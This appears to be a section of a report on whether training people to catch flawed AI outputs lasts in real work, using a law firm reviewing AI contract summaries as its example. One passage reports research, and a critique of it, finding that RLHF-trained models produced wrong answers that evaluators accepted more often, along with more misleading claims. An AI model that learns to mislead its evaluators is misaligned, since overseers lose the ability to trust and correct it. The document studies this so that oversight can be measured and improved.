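Suppose the law firm's course works as well as intervention A did, raising d′ from 1.10 to 1.96 in a well-run experiment. The experiment used short sessions, an even mix of flawed and sound summaries, and one AI model. At work, flaws are rarer, sessions are longer, staff forget what the course taught them, and the firm will eventually replace the model.

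### When flaws are rare

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this *low-prevalence effect* in a visual search experiment. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. The effect also occurs in medicine. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four cases per 1,000 women. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians did what looked like ordinary screening work, in which 1 percent of cases had cancer. They missed cancers that were found when half of the cases had cancer.

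When targets are rare, people mainly become more inclined to answer "absent", which corresponds to accepting an output. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g) toward that answer. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, fell by only 0.13 (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.37). The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, but the direction is hardly in doubt. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices.

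Suppose rarity moves the c of the law firm's staff from 0.3 to 1.2 and leaves d′ alone.

| | Untrained: hits, false alarms | Trained: hits, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, c = 0.3 | 60%, 20% | 75%, 10% |
| Real work, c = 1.2 | 26%, 4% | 41%, 1% |

At work, the course still adds 15 hits per 100 flawed summaries, but trained staff catch a smaller share of flaws there than untrained staff did in the experiment. Some of this drop is sensible, because the best criterion for flagging a summary is higher when flaws are rare. But the firm should not promise its clients a 75 percent detection rate.

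If flaws are rare, that could also lower reviewers' sensitivity in long documents. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which searchers have a second threshold, which sets how long they look before giving up. A reviewer who expects no flaw may stop reading before she reaches the faulty clause, so she has no evidence to judge.

The shift was larger when people learned the right answer after every trial, perhaps because they were told so often that nothing was there. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count milder cases as part of the rare category. Most overseers get little feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how much rarity will affect them.

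Several remedies for missing rare targets only make people more suspicious. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only when people were given bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that false alarms rose too.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off on a medical labeling platform. Their 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells, which appeared in 20 percent of the ordinary images. A third of all images were known items, and participants got feedback only on those. When half of the known items were cancerous instead of 20 percent, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

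With the 20 percent feedback, people missed 35 to 40 percent of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of healthy ones. Those rates give a c of about 0.4, which is about right if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The balanced feedback is therefore an improvement only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

Epping and colleagues also corrected for a misplaced cutoff after people had given their ratings. In one analysis, they adjusted each person's probability ratings separately, then averaged nine people's ratings for each image. The averages missed about 55 percent of cancerous cells. Raising the averages with a formula fitted to the known items cut misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms at only about 3 percent. Such a formula doesn't change the order of the images, so the group's ratings already separated the cells well and the cutoff was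 in the wrong place. Adding reviewers may not achieve the same improvement. In an earlier experiment where 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven people seemed to do slightly worse.

Another approach is to let people search before they see a computer's cues. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that this reduced misses without adding false alarms. But judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who judged first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first.

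There is less evidence about rare errors in AI outputs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set the error rate of an AI diagram-drawing tool at 10, 30 or 50 percent. The 577 participants used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the experiment didn't measure how well they detected errors. In the résumé experiment by Braun and colleagues, people caught a smaller share of the AI's errors when errors were rarer. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but the researchers reported only hits, not false alarms.

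The law firm could test its course at its real base rate, but that takes many more judgments. If 5 percent of summaries are flawed and c is 1.2, detecting a gain of 0.3 in d′ takes about 370 judgments of flawed summaries and 7,000 of sound ones in each group, compared with 640 of each in the balanced design. The firm could use fewer judgments by measuring the gain in d′ with an even mix, then running a smaller test at the real rate to find staff's threshold for calling a summary flawed.

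### Weeks after training and hours into a shift

A gain in sensitivity (d′) and a shift in the criterion may fade at different speeds, but there is little evidence on either. The skepticism that followed *Bad News* seemed to last for weeks only when players took repeated tests. The network meta-analysis can't show much about how a gain in d′ fades, because it found almost no average gain from inoculation.

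Studies of training for people who judge AI outputs have the same gap. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts right after the presentation, and Clerc and colleagues tested their students two days after the workshop, so neither result shows what people would remember three months later.

To find out whether the gain lasts, the firm could randomly assign trained staff to take a test either one week or three months after training. Each person should take only one test, because a test can refresh the training. Untrained staff should take the same tests at the same times.

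Long sessions may also affect whether a gain holds. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. Detection fell by 10 to 15 percent within the first half hour, according to the blogger Vivian Voss. The fall alone doesn't show whether observers noticed fewer jumps or became more reluctant to report them. The result may also not apply to document review, because overseers can reread a summary before moving on, whereas Mackworth's observers couldn't look again at a jump they had missed.

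In the heart-sound study, the physicians' unaided accuracy did not decline over 40 recordings. This is slight evidence against rapid fatigue, and tiredness probably doesn't explain why they did worse with the AI. However, their confidence in those unaided judgments did decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians, who had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, may have doubted themselves instead of the AI.

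An experiment with 40 items can't show what happens in the fifth hour of a shift. The firm could spread flawed and sound summaries evenly over a full working day, in random order, and compare both rates hour by hour.

### When the model improves

People can sometimes correct an AI because they know things it doesn't. This may partly explain why people with a chatbot outperformed the chatbot alone in the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations from that study and from a replication. Each data set had about 400 conversations for each kind of question.

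| Average number of messages a person sent | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, original study | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Factual questions, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Reading comprehension, original study | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reading comprehension, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 |

On factual questions, longer conversations and restarts were both associated with more wrong answers. People may have answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, but harder questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. There was no clear link on reading comprehension, so deference may explain only part of the original result.

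The advantage could shrink as the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a person knows 30 percent of the answers for certain and follows the model on the rest. If her knowledge is unrelated to the model's, she corrects 30 percent of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy of person and model together | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

Her hit rate is 30 percent in both rows, but she has fewer errors to catch with the better model. If that model also learns what she knows, her hit rate falls too, possibly to zero. Recchia and colleagues infer that the advantage diminishes as models improve, but they did not measure it across models.

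Errors may also become more convincing. Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people, or a program imitating their judgments, approve of. This could reward wrong outputs that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on two small models. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

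| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the general reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 41 to 48 percent. If evaluators had only become more trusting, the rate would have reached about 43 percent, because about half of the answers were right and fewer false alarms would have offset most of the extra misses. The actual rise was larger, so evaluators probably also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 43 percent estimate is rough, because the acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

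The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and its programs were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's version passed 58 percent and contained an easily found mistake. A course that taught people to look for contradictions or common bugs would have been much less useful after this change.

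It is less clear how often ordinary training has this effect. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Wen and colleagues' training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The program that gave the rewards was never given the passages, so a model trained this way could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. The critics retested one setup with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

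The criticism is strong evidence against treating the increases of 18 to 24 points as typical of RLHF. It doesn't refute the finding that evaluators accepted more of these particular wrong outputs, since the critics did not repeat the human study. An overseer's d′ with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict her d′ with the next.

Later work supports the concern but doesn't measure error detection. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80 percent, while unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, plausibly but without experimental evidence, that the errors left in AI-generated research will resemble those that people don't spot.

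The firm can test for this whenever it changes models. Reviewers with plenty of time and access to the original contracts should collect real errors from the new model. Collecting only the errors staff had already caught would leave out the ones they missed, which matter most. Staff could then judge old and new outputs in a random order without knowing which model wrote them.

### From headlines to long technical outputs

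Much of the evidence on training comes from news headlines, which differ from AI outputs in several ways.

| | News headline | Long technical output |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually one claim | Many claims, any of which may be wrong |
| Cues | Tone, source, plausibility | Missing steps, inconsistencies, results that don't fit |
| Verification | Experiments usually ask for a judgment on sight | The overseer may open the source or run the code |
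| Contact | Many unfamiliar sources | The same system every day |

Report length alone can greatly change an effect size. Suppose an overseer recognizes 60 percent of false claims and wrongly suspects 2 percent of true ones, which gives a d′ of 2.31. She then reviews reports of 50 claims each and rejects any with a claim she suspects. If her mistakes are independent, she rejects 85 percent of reports with one false claim, but also 64 percent of those with none, so her d′ for whole reports is only 0.69. Checking each suspicious claim before rejecting the report would remove most of those false alarms, so verification can matter more than her first impression.

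Repeated contact with a system could help or harm an overseer's judgment. She may learn that the system often omits exceptions, which would raise her sensitivity to that flaw. She may also learn that it is usually right and stop checking. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did this after four correct answers.

The measurement lessons from news research apply to AI outputs because they don't depend on the material. In both cases, an evaluator needs sound items as well as flawed ones, an untreated group, and separate estimates of d′ and c. Effect sizes vary with the material, so neither a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation from a game about fake news nor the skepticism that news readers often start with predicts the gain from a course on checking contracts. Both the gain and the initial skepticism need to be tested again on the outputs that overseers will see.

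### Monitoring with planted outputs

After the course, the firm can keep measuring both rates by mixing known summaries into the normal work.

1. **Build two matched stocks.** Collect flawed and sound summaries of similar length and subject from the current model, and have careful reviewers confirm which are which. Include flaws that staff have missed before.

2. **Plant only a few.** If 50 of 1,000 real summaries are flawed, adding ten of each kind raises the share of flaws from 5 to 5.9 percent. Adding 100 of each would raise it to 12.5 percent, which could itself make staff more suspicious.

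3. **Tell staff about the program, but not which items are planted.** The software must withdraw every planted summary after the decision, so that a flawed one never reaches a client.

4. **Keep some kinds of flaw out of the feedback.** In a visual search study, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses without moving the criterion, but the benefit depended on how often that kind of target was planted. Good scores on familiar plants may therefore hide poor detection of other flaws.

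5. **Track the team's hit and false-alarm rates together.** If ten people each judge five planted summaries of each kind per month, the standard error of the team's monthly d′ is at least 0.27. Comparing two quarters would reliably reveal only a fall of about 0.6 or more, and individual scores would be too noisy to use.

6. **Look for the cause of a change.** If both rates fall, staff have probably become readier to accept. If hits fall and false alarms don't, they may be tired, may have forgotten the training, or may face flaws that are harder to see. After a model update, replace the stocks and measure again.

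Planted items may not be enough to protect clients from missed flaws. In breast screening, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting planted items did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. The firm should still pay for a second reader for summaries where a miss would be very harmful.
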